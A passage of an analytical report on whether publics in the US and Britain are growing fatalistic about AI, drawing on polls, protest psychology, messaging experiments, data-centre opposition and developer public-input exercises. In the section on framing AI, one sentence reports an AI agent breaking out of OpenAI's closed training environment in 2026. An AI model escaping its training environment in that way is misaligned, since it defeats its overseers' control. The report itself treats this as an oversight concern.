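The privacy surveys by Turow and colleagues allow a better guess, because they did count the people who gave both answers. In both 2015 and 2022, the overlap was only two or three points larger than chance would have produced, and the two attitudes were only weakly correlated, at just under 0.2. If the link is equally weak for AI, about 39% of Americans want more control over AI in their lives and think they have little. That is a large share, but far smaller than the 74% whom Turow and colleagues counted as resigned about their data.

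Even the 39% may include people who are not resigned. Pew asked how much control people had, and someone with none today may expect to get some next year. If Ruth had just discovered an AI assistant in her accounting software, she might say that she had no control over it but wanted some, and that she was about to call the company to demand it.

The change since 2024 doesn't suggest people are giving up, either. The share of Americans who wanted more control rose from 55% to 61% in a year, while the share who were unsure fell from 26% to 21% and the share who were comfortable with the control they had fell from 19% to 17%. If people were coming to want only as much control as they thought they could get, the share who were comfortable should have risen.

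The age pattern is another reason for caution about generalising from the gloomy pupils in the German workshops. Young American adults are the least likely to say they lack control, yet they are more pessimistic about AI than older adults. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Someone can expect AI to harm society and still feel able to decide whether to use it. The under-30s in these surveys are older than the German pupils and live in another country, so their answers do not refute the German findings.

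### What it means to have no say

The most striking result in the American polls is Verasight's finding that 78.4% of respondents felt they had little or no say in how companies and government develop and regulate AI. This combines the 48.7% who felt they had no say at all with the 29.7% who felt they had "not much". The 7.1% who felt they had a say "very much" may be more surprising, since it is hard to think what an ordinary citizen could mean by that.

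The question covered both developing and regulating AI, and two kinds of organisation, in a single answer. Ruth might feel that she has a voter's small say in what the government does but none in what OpenAI builds, and she would have to average the two. Verasight also did not publish a comparison with any other subject. If 78% of the same people would also report having no say in drug prices or interest rates, the finding reflects their view of politics and business in general. Evidence of fatalism about AI in particular would require a higher percentage for AI than for those subjects.

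The poll does show that most people who felt they had little or no say still wanted rules. In the same survey, 73.7% said that political campaigns should always have to disclose when they use AI to write or generate messages. Adding the two percentages and subtracting 100, as with Pew's figures, shows that at least 52% of the sample both felt they had little or no say and wanted this rule.

### Confidence that changes with the president

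Whether Americans have confidence in their government to regulate AI seems to depend partly on who is in office. Gottfried and colleagues report that between 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and February 2026, when Donald Trump was, the share of Democrats without confidence rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The shift would probably have been smaller if many of the 67% of Americans who lack confidence thought that no government could regulate AI.

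The Rutgers researchers found a similar partisan reversal in a question about AI itself. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans expressed confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, although confidence across the whole population had barely moved. A belief that AI's course is fixed would not obviously make anyone trust AI more after an election, so these answers look much more like judgements about the people in charge than signs of fatalism.

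That explanation doesn't cover everyone, because most Republicans still lacked confidence in the government under a president of their own party. They may think that Congress is useless, that officials don't understand the technology, or that AI is beyond anyone's control, but their answers to the question don't show which.

It isn't clear that distrust is growing, either. Pew's five-point rise since 2024 is modest. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government to regulate AI properly, a share that has changed little since 2023.

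### Do fatalists ask for rules?

Americans who are most pessimistic about AI are more likely than the most optimistic to want more regulation. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 83% of those who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. If despair about AI made people lose interest in regulating it, the pessimists' figure would be the lower one.

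This is good evidence that pessimism and indifference are different, but weaker evidence against fatalism. The question was about what the government had done so far, and a fatalist can say that it did too little and also think that it is now too late. The Associated Press poll has a similar gap, because people can call it extremely important that the government keep AI under human control without believing that it will or can. Rutgers' question was about what should happen, and 59% chose strict regulation, but people can want that without any hope of getting it.

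Demand for regulation also held steady over the summer. It was 65% in the center's first survey and 68% in the second, a difference small enough to be chance. Among the 1,241 people interviewed both times, the average movement towards "too little" was 3.4 points, with a margin of error that just included zero. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, too large a change to be chance.

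Longer trends give no clear sign of people becoming numb to AI. Kennedy and colleagues report that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's spread into daily life in 2021 and 38% in 2022. This rose to 52% in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and had barely changed by June 2025 (50%). Anger has risen more recently. The Rutgers researchers found that 19% of Americans were angry about AI in late 2024 and 30% in August 2026. They recruited respondents online without random sampling, so their exact figures are less reliable than Pew's, but the rise is large.

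Growing anger counts against the idea that the public is sinking into apathy, though angry people can still be fatalists.

Americans who want AI rules also have trouble expressing that preference through a party. The Associated Press reported that few thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 24% said that Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have handled AI regulation about the same as he had, the largest share giving that answer for any of eight policy areas. A voter who sees no difference between the parties on AI has a reason to doubt that her vote will change AI policy, even if she thinks a determined government could change it.

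### Six groups in Britain

Diffusion.Au produced its British study with the firm CPS Insights. YouGov collected responses from 2,911 people from 27 November to 19 December 2025, and weighting reduced the effective sample to 2,774. The report is partly a campaign manual. It advises politicians to back an independent regulator, tells funders which campaigns to support, and proposes a message whose "villain" is a handful of American technology billionaires. This advocacy is a reason to separate the figures from the report's interpretation of them, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

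The central finding is that 85% wanted stronger laws and 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI. At least 65% must have held both views. The only alternative offered to stronger laws was relying on the industry's voluntary guidelines, and stronger laws would probably have drawn less support beside an option such as enforcing existing ones. Still, other British research also found majority support for regulation. Diffusion.Au cites a tracking study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which support rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024–25.

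A policy researcher in one of Diffusion.Au's focus groups distrusted the government but still wanted rules, which is the opposite of fatalism. She argued that only government can make rules, so people must demand a government capable of making them: "Not that we give up on rules because we've given up on government."

Diffusion.Au also used a statistical method that groups people who answer in similar ways, and arrived at six "mindsets".

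| Group | Share of adults | Concerned about AI | Have used AI | Political activity in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24% | 83% | 31% | No figure |
| Alarmed Populists | 20% | 97% | 52% | 57% signed a petition |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16% | 81% | 82% | 53% signed a petition |
| Market Optimists | 16% | 27% | 81% | 45% did nothing |
| Hopeful Regulators | 13% | 46% | 83% | No figure |
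| Uncertain Middle | 11% | 62% | 44% | 53% did nothing |

The "Disengaged Traditionalists", a quarter of Britain, are mainly older people who don't use AI or think about it much, rather than people who have given up. Two-thirds are 55 or over and almost half are retired. Their concern is high, and 40% intended to vote for Reform UK, an anti-establishment party, so many of them had not withdrawn from politics. One retiree whom Diffusion.Au quotes as typical of the group said, "I'm glad I'm the age I am now." He may think AI can't be stopped, or he may just expect to die before it affects him much.

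The Alarmed Populists show that people can distrust the government and still be politically active. Only 3% of them trusted the government to control AI, yet at least 94% wanted stronger laws. More than half had signed a petition in the past year, and about a quarter had contacted their member of Parliament. Diffusion.Au reports more generally that the 85% who favour stronger regulation are more politically active, and more likely to vote, than the 10% who prefer voluntary guidelines.

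This comparison is useful for judging who would act to defend an AI law, but it is weak evidence about resignation, mainly because it groups people by whether they want rules and not by whether they think rules are achievable. The petitions could also have been about any subject. Supporters of regulation may differ from its opponents in age, education or political interest, and the comparison doesn't adjust for that.

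Diffusion.Au did sort people by something like the second belief in April 2026, in five online focus groups with 48 people. Its lead author classified 13 as "activated", meaning they thought that institutions could act on AI and that demanding action was worthwhile. Nine were "resigned", and the other 26 expressed both attitudes during a two-hour session. So many people expressed both that a single poll answer may not reflect a settled view.

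The resigned and activated participants also tended to talk about different things. Resigned participants began with AI, ChatGPT or robots, moved on to machines outpacing people, and ended in dread. Activated participants began with the rich and powerful and went on to complain that industry was writing the rules. This fits the view that people need somebody to blame before they can be angry. However, only one person coded the transcripts, with an AI system as a cross-check, and another coder might have classified them differently.

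The 19% who were resigned are not a reliable estimate for the country, because four of the groups represented particular mindsets and the fifth consisted of women thinking of leaving the Labour Party in closely fought constituencies. None represented the Disengaged Traditionalists, the people most likely to have stopped paying attention. Diffusion.Au's definition of "resigned" also combines people who think it is too late to act with people who think industry has captured the system. A more independent regulator might change the second belief, which is about the people in power, but the first is about AI and would survive a change of government.

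Diffusion.Au has weaker evidence for its claim about voting, that distrust of government directs anxiety about AI towards Reform. In its own regional figures, Reform gained 21 points in Scotland, where 51% of people had no trust at all in the government on AI, but 11 points in the East Midlands, where 64% had none.

### Is AI's course fixed?

None of these national surveys asked people whether AI's development could still be changed. *Live Science* put a similar question to its readers, and more than 1,700 answered. According to the headline of its article, *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, readers thought it was too late to stop AI's progression, but the article also reported that 46% believed humanity must stop developing it now. A reader could easily believe both, but a poll that makes her choose will record only one of those views. The readers also chose to take part,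 so their answers can't be taken to represent the public's.

Commentators sometimes treat survey questions about what people expect as evidence of fatalism. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* described Americans as seeing AI's expansion as "all but inevitable", citing an Ipsos poll question about what they expected. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Ipsos asks people in 30 countries whether AI products will profoundly change their daily lives in the next three to five years. But someone can expect her taxes to go up next year without thinking that the government has no choice. She may even expect AI to spread because she is confident that politicians won't restrain it, although she thinks they could.

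The belief that AI is inevitable is better documented among American legislators than among their constituents. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal, who took part in the Senate hearings, argued that pausing or curbing AI's development was unfeasible. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control AI, added, "It's going to evolve." He expressed two beliefs, that he is powerless and that AI is inevitable, and a poll would need a separate question for each.

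There is even less evidence from outside the United States and Britain. In many of the countries Ipsos surveyed, the share of people who said AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks grew between 2022 and 2025. That is hard to reconcile with growing pessimism worldwide, although people can be fatalistic about AI and still expect it to do more good than harm. In Australia, Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that almost two-thirds of people thought AI was moving too fast. The campaign also says in its summary that "most" Australians think the risks outweigh the benefits, but the figure it gives is 46%. Neither source measures whether people feel able to influence AI.

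The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than "fatalism is forming". Many Americans feel they personally have little control over AI or say in its regulation, and perhaps two in five also want more control over it in their own lives. Large majorities in both countries doubt their governments but still want them to act. Almost no one has measured whether people think the public as a whole is powerless, which is what fatalism means.

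### Questions that would find the fatalists

Pollsters could measure fatalism about AI by asking four questions about one decision, such as whether companies may train AI on their customers' private records. Would you like a say in this? Could you affect it yourself? Could people like you affect it by acting together? Could the government change it if it wanted to?

Ruth would probably answer no to the second question and yes to the other three. She feels powerless on her own but has some faith in her professional association and in the law. A fatalist would say no to the second and third questions, but might say yes to the fourth if she thinks that ministers could act but will never listen. Someone who believes the outcome is inevitable would say no to the last three. The first question separates those who mind from those who don't. Existing polls would record most of these people in the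 same way, as feeling that they have little or no say.

The answers would depend on which decision pollsters asked about, so they would need to repeat the questions for AI's pace and for whether more powerful systems will exist at all. Asking another random group the same questions about drug prices would show how much of the fatalism was about AI. To find out whether fatalism was forming, pollsters would have to interview the same people again every year or so. The Annenberg Public Policy Center already has a suitable panel, as 93% of those it interviewed in the spring of 2026 answered again in the summer.

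## Whether feeling powerless stops people acting

Polls can show how many people feel powerless over AI, but not whether the feeling keeps them from acting. Anger may lead people to protest even when they expect to lose, and those who expect to win may leave protesting to others. Few studies of AI have recorded what people do, so some of the best evidence comes from research on protest and climate change.

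### What moves people to protest

*Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined 182 findings on why people take part in collective action, such as petitions and demonstrations. It compared three influences: a sense of injustice, the belief that the group can achieve its aims by acting together (collective efficacy), and identification with the group. Each had a correlation of roughly 0.35 with collective action, and each still mattered when the researchers allowed for the other two.

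People who think their group can't win are therefore less likely to act, as the case against fatalism assumes. But that correlation means collective efficacy accounts for only about 12% of the differences between people in how likely they are to act. Someone who is furious and strongly attached to her group may act even if she has little hope. Many of the studies also measured whether people said they would act, which is easier than acting.

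The belief that mattered was about what the group could achieve. Ruth has more faith in her professional association than in her own consultation reply, so these findings give no reason to expect her to stay out of a campaign the association organised. The polls that asked Americans about their own control over AI, or their own say in it, did not measure this belief about the group.

Van Zomeren and colleagues also found that perceived injustice and efficacy predicted action better when people faced an incidental disadvantage, such as one unwelcome decision, than when they faced a structural one, such as lasting discrimination. Identity predicted action in both cases. AI as a whole looks more like a structural problem, because there is no single decision to reverse and the people it affects don't yet think of themselves as a group.

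People who lose hope may also change how they act rather than become passive. Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Radical Group Behavior*, studied German students protesting against tuition fees, and Muslims in India and Britain. People who thought their group could succeed were more willing to join ordinary protests. Support for violence and other extreme action did not follow this pattern, and was sometimes stronger among people who thought success less likely. A government that counted only letters and peaceful marches might wrongly conclude that these people were apathetic.

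### Fatalism about the climate

Researchers have studied fatalism about climate change more directly than fatalism about AI. In *Unstoppable Climate Change?* (2019), Mayer and Smith used survey data from several countries and found that people who thought climate change was unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour and less willing to pay to address it. Critics of AI fatalism expect a similar effect. But people may also decide that a problem is unstoppable because they don't want to pay for a solution.

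An experiment can test whether feeling powerless causes people to act less. In *Climate Change Helplessness and the (De)moralization of Individual Energy Behavior* (2017), Salomon, Preston and Tannenbaum gave people different messages about whether actions such as turning down the heating made a difference. Those who read that their behaviour had no meaningful effect felt less moral obligation to save energy and were less inclined to do it. In another study, people who read this message reported using more energy a week later.

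This is good evidence that telling people they are powerless can make them do less. The effect seems to have arisen partly because participants who thought their actions had no effect stopped regarding them as right or wrong. However, the experiment was about private conduct at home. A person who decides that turning down her own thermostat is pointless may conclude that only a law would work, and push harder for one.

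Gloomy messages can also have opposite effects on easy and difficult actions. *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 short interventions on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Frightening information about the consequences of climate change increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media more than any other intervention did. But it reduced the number of trees they earned through a tedious task, in which the researchers had a real tree planted for each page of numbers a participant checked.

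None of the 11 interventions increased tree planting, and several reduced it, so gloomy messages were not the only problem. Having to read or write something first may have used up people's patience. Still, the result is a reason not to judge messages about AI by how many people share them, because posting an alarming video takes seconds and writing a useful reply to a consultation may take an evening.

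### A politician's speech and a petition

The largest experiment on AI and political action, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), was about jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned participants to read one of three short statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. They then asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether the participant would sign one of three Change.org petitions.

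The optimistic statement promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement called the effects uncertain and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. The petitions took the same three positions.

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% said they would sign a petition. The table shows how much each statement raised or lowered these figures, in percentage points.

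| | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Would sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 |
| Would sign, United States only | −5.1 | −5.1 | +2.4 |
| Would sign, Germany only | −1.4 | −2.2 | +1.2 |
| Would sign, Italy only | −1.9 | −3.0 | −0.7 |

The pessimistic statement made people want more intervention but left their willingness to sign essentially unchanged, since the 0.8-point difference is well within what chance could produce. If pessimism about AI stopped people acting, signing should have fallen among those who read that statement. It fell only among people who read the optimistic or balanced statement. When the countries are analysed separately, the United States is the only one where those falls are too large to be chance, although the differences between countries could also be chance.

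Among participants over 65, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign a petition by 6.7 points. The theory that fatalism makes people passive would predict the opposite, especially since people of about this age were the most likely to say they had little or no control over AI in their lives in Kennedy and colleagues' American survey. However, Battiston and colleagues compared many subgroups, so this result may be due to chance.

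The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, fits two of the three statements better than the third. Reassurance may explain some of the fall, because a person who hears that AI will create jobs has less reason to sign anything. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, another American experiment with 2,142 people, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that positive messages about AI and the environment reduced support for regulation. An AI company that wanted to avoid regulation might do better with optimism than with talk of inevitability.

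Reassurance explains the effect of the balanced statement less well, since that statement increased demand for intervention while reducing willingness to sign. Perhaps people who had read both sides were less sure which petition to choose. Participants who read a statement also had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, which may have tired them. But fatigue can't explain why those who read the pessimistic statement, and had to answer questions too, stayed just as willing to sign.

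Saying in a survey that you would sign a petition is far from political action. About 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only about 3% did so when they received a link at the end, or roughly one in fifteen of those who had said they would. Because Change.org did not show which statement each signer had read, we can't tell from the experiment whether the statements affected real signatures.

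Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups. One speech may have little effect compared with years of headlines and several elections, so a long campaign could have larger effects in either direction.

The experiment also did not test the belief that nobody can do anything about AI's harms, which is the belief that matters most to the argument about fatalism. All three statements presented the advance of AI as given, differed on whether it would be good or bad, and included a promise that the politician would act. Participants who read the pessimistic statement were therefore told that AI would harm workers, but also that a leader wanted to help.

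### Deadlines and disasters

Telling people when AI will arrive is a little closer to telling them that it is inevitable. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tried this with 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups each read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions by a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060), while a fourth group received no date.

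The forecast dates hardly changed people's support for policies such as retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Support should have fallen if confident forecasts made people give up on government, or risen if urgency mobilised them. UC Merced gives conflicting accounts of whether the nearer dates caused more worry about jobs, but says that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly, perhaps because people found it more believable. Participants who didn't believe the forecast may not have felt that AI was inevitable.

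Information about harm that has already happened seems to have a stronger effect. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more supportive of completely stopping AI development and use. Even among those who had not read about deception, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a ban. Learning that others were using AI to manipulate voters increased people's demand for rules, even though it could easily have made them feel less in control.

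In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI harms on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity). Participants repeatedly saw four messages and chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst.

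This method ranks messages but doesn't show whether any of them works. The top message might have made many people willing to act, or all 18 might have changed nobody's mind. The study had no control group, and nobody measured what participants did afterwards. With only three messages per theme, the wording of each one also had a large effect on the theme's average. One odd line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

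Feeling powerless might explain the ranking. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, argues that a story in which everyone dies leaves people feeling powerless because it gives them "no role to play". Trippenbach and colleagues think the ranking arises because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They didn't ask people how much power they thought they had, so their test can't show which explanation is right.

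Jobs may be a worse subject for campaigners than the ranking suggests. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The German pupils who blamed their willpower for the hours they spent on apps thought much the same way. These people don't seem to have given up, since they intend to act on the problem, but their plans put no pressure on governments or companies.

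Warnings of disaster also become more persuasive when they include a real example. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups in which warnings of catastrophe based on remarks by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei came across as conjecture. In the second round, the researchers replaced those remarks with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious considered the new version much more persuasive. This suggests that the low ranking of existential risk in October 2025 may not be permanent, though people who are horrified in a focus group will not necessarily act afterward.

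### Telling people that humans control AI

If people feel powerless because they see AI as a force that acts by itself, a better explanation of how it works might help. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends describing AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it isn't conscious in the way humans are. It also recommends mentioning the people who choose the data, design the programs and decide what to use them for. A related guide, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), claims that separating AI from human intelligence "reduces fatalism and fear".

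The research behind this advice involved 8,255 people, but its evidence on fatalism is limited. Three survey experiments compared people who read a message with people who read none. The results FrameWorks Institute highlights from these experiments concern misunderstandings about AI and awareness of biased data. Its evidence that people came to see AI as something humans can control comes from focus groups and interviews. The focus groups, held in August 2023, had 36 participants.

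The experiments included questions on collective efficacy, such as whether "we, as a society, can reduce bias in AI". Separate questions covered government and corporations. But the experiments ended in March 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for more than a few months. They were also about bias, and a person could be confident that society can reduce bias in AI while believing that nobody can slow AI down.

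A more serious problem with the advice is that some participants who had feared AI might one day take over were apparently reassured to hear that it isn't conscious. But a system can escape human control without being conscious, as the AI agent that broke out of OpenAI's closed training environment in 2026 showed. A message that makes people feel more powerful is of much use to oversight only if it does so by telling them something true about who makes decisions, rather than by giving them a poor reason to stop worrying.

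### The missing experiment

No known experiment has varied whether AI itself seemed inevitable and then recorded what people did. This is a large gap, because much of the argument about AI fatalism is about how claims of inevitability affect the people who hear them.

The AI study closest to this question may be *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), in which Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found that Americans who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than those who read about it as "Pandora's box". Pandora's box implies something both irreversible and terrible, so the comparison can't separate the effect of inevitability from the effect of danger. In *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information* (2024), Wu, Zhang and colleagues found in seven experiments that people felt less threatened by AI when a description made unemployment seem less likely. An outcome that seems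 certain might therefore alarm people more than a doubtful one, and that alarm could provoke them to act as easily as discourage them.

Psychologists have run experiments on other topics that vary how inevitable a change seems. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons told some people that a restriction on their freedom was sure to take effect, and others that there was a small chance it would not. Compared with a comparison group, the first group viewed the restriction more favourably and the second viewed it less favourably.

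If people respond to AI as they did to the restrictions in the experiments, a person who is certain that AI will transform her job may start to find reasons to like the idea (an adaptive preference), but she may resent it more if she sees even a slim chance of preventing it. Americans' growing anger about AI would then suggest that many of them don't think its course is settled. But the experiments measured opinions of restrictions of the kind a government might impose, and people may respond differently to a technology than to a rule.

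Believing that AI can't be stopped can also lead people to try to regulate it instead. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* criticises Senator Richard Blumenthal for dismissing a pause that he knew many experts had called for. Blumenthal had given up on stopping AI, but in September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to have a licence.

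A direct test would have to separate these beliefs. Suppose the ministry had not yet decided whether software companies may train AI on their customers' records. Researchers could tell one group of bookkeepers only that more capable AI was coming whatever the government did, tell a second group the same but add that the rules on records were still open, and tell a third group nothing. They would then send all three groups a link to the real consultation and count the replies. If the first group replied less than the third, the claim that more capable AI is inevitable would have discouraged people from trying to influence the rules on it. If the second group replied as often as the third, a truthful reminder that the rules were still open would be enough to prevent that effect.

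### The fight over data centres

Many Americans were already trying to stop data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI depends on, while researchers were asking people whether they would sign petitions. In August 2025, after crowded public meetings, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a huge development called Project Blue. That month, St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting new data centres for a year. In September, Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis shortly before the council was due to vote.

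Citing the data service Heatmap Pro, Axios reported that developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. The investment bank Morgan Stanley called public opposition an emerging "binding constraint" on construction. Developers also cancel projects because they can't get electricity or money, so opposition won't have caused every cancellation. But investors have a strong interest in knowing what delays construction, and they evidently didn't regard the public as powerless.

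Opposition then grew quickly. In the spring of 2026 and again that summer, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether they would support or oppose new data centres in their area.

| | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 49% | 61% |
| Strongly oppose | 31% | 44% |
| Support | 21% | 14% |
| Oppose, Democrats | 57% | 69% |
| Oppose, Republicans | 39% | 54% |
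| Oppose, people aged 65 and over | 41% | 57% |
| Oppose, frequent AI users | 48% | 60% |

Most participants answered both surveys, so the Annenberg Public Policy Center could also check whether individuals had changed their minds. On average they had, by about as much as the overall figures had shifted. Most Republicans were opposed by the summer, although President Trump wants AI companies to build quickly. Frequent users of AI were nearly as opposed as people who never used it (64%), which suggests that many opponents were content to use AI but did not want the buildings nearby.

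Opinion of AI itself did not shift in the same way. In the spring, 42% expected it to harm the country, compared with 39% in the summer, a difference small enough to be chance. So something about data centres must have changed people's minds, such as electricity bills, noise, water or news of other towns' campaigns. In the spring survey, 38% expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs, and 14% expected a good one.

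This limits what we can learn about fatalism from the campaigns. Residents also fight landfills, motorways and wind farms, and a person can keep a data centre off her road while believing that AI will advance regardless. She may be right, because the company can build somewhere else. After the vote in Tucson, Project Blue's developer went ahead with plans for the same site outside the city limits, but switched from water cooling to air cooling. The residents who wanted no data centre had lost, at least for the time being, but they had helped to bring about the change in cooling.

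Even so, it is hard to call the public resigned when people pack council meetings to oppose some of the richest companies in the world. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that some towns had to move meetings on data centres outdoors to fit everyone, while protests about AI safety drew much smaller crowds. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* collects other examples of people and groups defying claims that AI is inevitable. A collection of successes can't show how common such resistance is, but it disproves the strongest version of the fatalism theory, in which nobody resists.

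### Why people act there

People who live near a proposed data centre know which land the company wants, and they may already know one another from school or church. This local connection gives them the shared identity that van Zomeren and colleagues found important, and the proposal gives them a particular decision to be angry about, even if they disagree about AI. By contrast, the people whose records an AI company uses for training are scattered across the world and mostly don't know who the others are.

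The residents also have somebody to persuade. In many places, a company needs permission to build from a council or planning board, whose members can vote no and face voters at the next election. If a company wanted to build beside Ruth's house, she could speak at the hearing and watch the vote. No board has to approve a new language model before a company releases it. When her software company changed its terms, she could only choose whether to click "accept".

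Early victories against data centres probably made later ones easier. Residents who read that a town like theirs has stopped a data centre have evidence that opposition can work, and they may also learn which arguments persuaded the council. This fits Baratta and colleagues' work on the benefits of experiencing control, though that work studied rats turning a wheel, which is very different from people opposing a project at a town meeting. A victory over the terms on which companies train AI would be much harder to see, because the software would look the same afterwards.

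These explanations suggest that people who do not act are being realistic about their chances rather than helpless. When action had a reasonable chance of working, large numbers of people took it, as they did with the iPhone tracking prompt. However, the people who came to the meetings may never have felt powerless. If the most resigned residents stayed at home, the turnout would be little evidence about them.

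Differences in local planning rules could help researchers test whether feeling powerless stops people acting. Until March 2025, Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, let developers build them in some areas without a vote by the county board. Researchers could compare similar places where a board must approve each data centre with places where it need not. Before a proposed data centre became news in either place, they would ask residents whether they could affect such decisions alone, and whether they could do so together. They would then record who wrote to officials, attended meetings or joined a campaign. If residents who had felt powerless became active mainly where the board had to vote, they had probably been inactive because they thought they had little chance of success. If they stayed inactive in both places while equally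 worried neighbours who had not felt powerless took part, the feeling itself would be a barrier.

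## How resignation would distort public input into AI values

A developer that asks the public which values its AI should follow can read the answers in private and do as it likes, whereas a council voting on a data centre has to decide in front of residents. A resigned person therefore has more reason to doubt that answering the developer is worth her time. If people like her don't answer, the developer may train its systems on the views of people who are more hopeful than most.

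### How developers have asked

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public input on AI, asked about a thousand Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles. An AI grader picks which of two responses better fits a principle, and the model learns from many such choices. Anthropic's staff had written the principles, and the company wanted to see what the public would write.

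In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults through a survey company, matched to the national population by age, gender, income and region. They told participants at the start that their answers would become rules for training a chatbot. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and could add their own. Moderators narrowed the 1,127 submitted statements to 275, and the researchers turned the most widely accepted of these into principles.

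They then trained one experimental model on the public's principles and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's. The two sets shared about half their ideas, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The public's model showed less social bias and did about as well at maths and language. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

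The company has since rewritten that document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic staff and "several Claude models" among its authors and includes thanks to colleagues and external reviewers. An article in Lawfare left open whether outsiders who examine the constitution will have any real authority to amend it.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States and all able to read English. They did not have to read the Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained the ranking. The researchers compared these rankings with those of an AI model applying the Spec and found about 80% agreement. Most of the disagreements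 concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and set others aside. It published the outcome and the data, so participants could look up what had happened. But it did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs international exercises called *Global Dialogues*, recruiting people through Prolific, a website that pays them to take part in studies. In sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, participants discuss questions about AI and vote on one another's ideas. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) lists seven rounds of roughly 1,000 people each. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports over 10,000 participants across six rounds in 2025, which is hard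 to reconcile with those figures. It also reports that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to test assumptions and plan evaluations. A participant could not tell from this whether what she said changed how any model behaves.

In the newest method, AI agents speak for people who lack the time. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 people divide a budget among four AI safety priorities in three ways. Participants argued their own case in a discussion with AI agents, let an agent interview them and argue for them, and gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to speak for themselves, though they rated being represented by an agent as fairer and more satisfying than relying on the single AI. The study was a test of the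 method, and simulated people made up the rest of each group.

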